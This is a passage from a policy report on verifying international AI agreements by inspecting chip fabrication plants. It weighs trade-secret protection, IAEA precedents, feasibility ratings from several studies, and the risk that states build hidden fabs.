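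### Secrets, clean rooms and borders

An inspector who can see enough to verify a fab's output may also learn how the fab works. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe this kind of conflict as the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may make it less secure. They consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They are mainly concerned with sensitive uses of AI by armies and intelligence agencies. At a fab, the most sensitive information is likely to be the manufacturing recipe.

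Nuclear inspectors have had to deal with similar secrets. During inspections under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, a soft cover over the front end of an opened missile let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design. States have also accepted cameras near secret uranium centrifuges. Baker cites a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency disclosing confidential safeguards information since 1970.

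That is a good record, but it comes from the IAEA itself. A rival country would also gain more from the recipe for a leading chip process than from the layout of most nuclear plants. The low-resolution camera at the wafer store would serve the same purpose as the soft cover. Process secrets would be much harder to protect with inspectors walking among the machines, so it makes sense to do as much of the checking as possible on finished wafers and chips.

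A chip plant's clean rooms would slow down a surprise inspection. Dust from skin and clothing can ruin a chip, so everyone who enters has to wear a full suit, and the inspectors' equipment would have to be just as clean.

A full plan of a fab would also soon be out of date, because fabs regularly add machines, move them and introduce new products, whereas the pipes at Rokkasho are meant to stay as inspectors documented them. Inspectors could instead concentrate on the lithography machines, which are few and very large. Wasil's group points out that one company, ASML, makes the type needed for the most advanced chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also lists cameras and exit checks at such suppliers as possible measures, which would help inspectors learn of a machine before it reached a secret room.

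Inspectors would need access in several countries, because a single AI chip may contain a logic die from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Taiwan is the most delicate case. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues think a similar arrangement could cover its chip plants. But China would have to accept the arrangement, and might object to anything that treated Taiwan as a state.

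No inspectorate has a legal right to enter the world's fabs to count and check chip output. The draft treaty would create an inspectorate with that right, including a division for chip tracking and manufacturing safeguards. The United States and China would also run their own checks. States that suspected a violation could request a challenge inspection, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

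Baker draws on the IAEA's history to recommend that such a body start with a limited system whose powers can grow without a new treaty. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and states at that time would have considered unannounced inspections an unacceptable violation of their sovereignty. Later improvements spread quickly when a majority vote was enough, but took years longer when national legislatures had to ratify them.

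If a state refused to admit inspectors, a cruder option would be to shut its fabs down. Satellite images and electricity monitoring could help confirm a shutdown from outside, but they would not show which chips a working fab was making.

### Conflicting judgements of feasibility

The published verdicts range from "high" to "low", partly because they are about different things. The most pessimistic is in Krawec (2026), *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, which assesses whether each of 24 IAEA tools could work for AI. One of these tools is the itemised inventory that every nuclear plant has to report.

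| Source | What it judges | Verdict | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs | High feasibility, in under a year | Political will like that in the United States after 9/11 |
| Krawec | Inventory reports on the hardware in data centres | Low feasibility | An international body with the power to demand them |
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on computing in data centres | Not verifiable today, but verifiable in five years | Serious effort on new equipment |
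| Baker | Rules on large training runs, checked through features built into chips | Qualified optimism | Inspection methods that protect secrets, and a first system that can grow |
| Baker and colleagues | Rules on AI development and use with thousands of chips | States could become confident | Progress on unsolved research problems |

Only Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspection itself. They rate it "high", meaning that they know of no major technical hurdle. They describe their assumptions as very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their ratings, which they made quickly. Krawec's low rating is for data centres, but the reason for it applies equally to fabs: without a central authority, nobody can compel a company to report. The two judgements are compatible because the technology for inspecting a fab largely exists, even though nobody has the authority to use it.

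Krawec rates some other measures more favorably. A public database of news, company announcements and shipping data could start without any government's permission, and she rates its feasibility as high. She gives voluntary reporting by AI companies a medium rating. Neither would reveal a falsified yield, but a database could help inspectors notice that a fab had bought more machines than its declared output required.

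Baker and colleagues want states to have six largely independent ways of detecting a violation:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The first three are for chips in use, and states could circumvent them until researchers solve several problems. The other three depend on people and need relatively little preparation. They could also work at a fab, because many employees would probably have to keep quiet about a secret production line. Scher and Thiergart's version of fab inspection includes staff interviews.

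Counting chips at the fab would add another check by limiting how many a state could have in a hidden data centre. Fab inspections would also support the first of the six methods, because a security feature inside a chip is of little use if the plant that made the chip secretly altered it. Baker's group calls untrusted suppliers a severe problem.

### The case against copying the IAEA

Krawec notes that experts have often dismissed the idea of an "IAEA for AI" because the technology, the means of enforcement and the role of states all differ. These objections are rather general, but sceptics can draw a more specific one from the history that Baker reviews.

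The IAEA's original safeguards concentrated on declared plants, and states that wanted a bomb built secret ones. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all did so while under comprehensive safeguards. Part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to plants that inspectors visited. The negotiators of the original safeguards had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret plant, and that most states could not master all the steps of making nuclear fuel. People who propose fab inspections now make similar assumptions about secret fabs.

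One of the IAEA's best tools for finding secret nuclear plants is collecting and identifying the tiny particles that uranium enrichment scatters. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, so a state might pass every inspection at its declared chip plants while making chips somewhere else.

A leading fab is much harder to copy than a small nuclear plant. It needs lithography machines that only one company makes, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip production. States also strengthened the IAEA's powers after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, and Baker knows of no major failure of the stronger system up to 2023.

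This reply seems convincing today for the most advanced chips. It is weaker for older designs, which need less specialised machines, and it may not hold for long. Scher and Thiergart themselves worry that highly capable AI could help a state develop other ways of making chips. Inspections at declared fabs would still be worthwhile, because a state that could not cheat there would have to build and hide a whole supply chain.

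The objection that a few hundred hidden dies could matter and would fit in a coat pocket is harder to answer. Nobody knows how often the methods described here would catch them. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team invents ways to cheat and another looks for ways to detect it. A willing chip maker could run a physical version without waiting for a treaty. One team would hide 100 marked wafers in normal production, and another would have ten surprise visits to find them.
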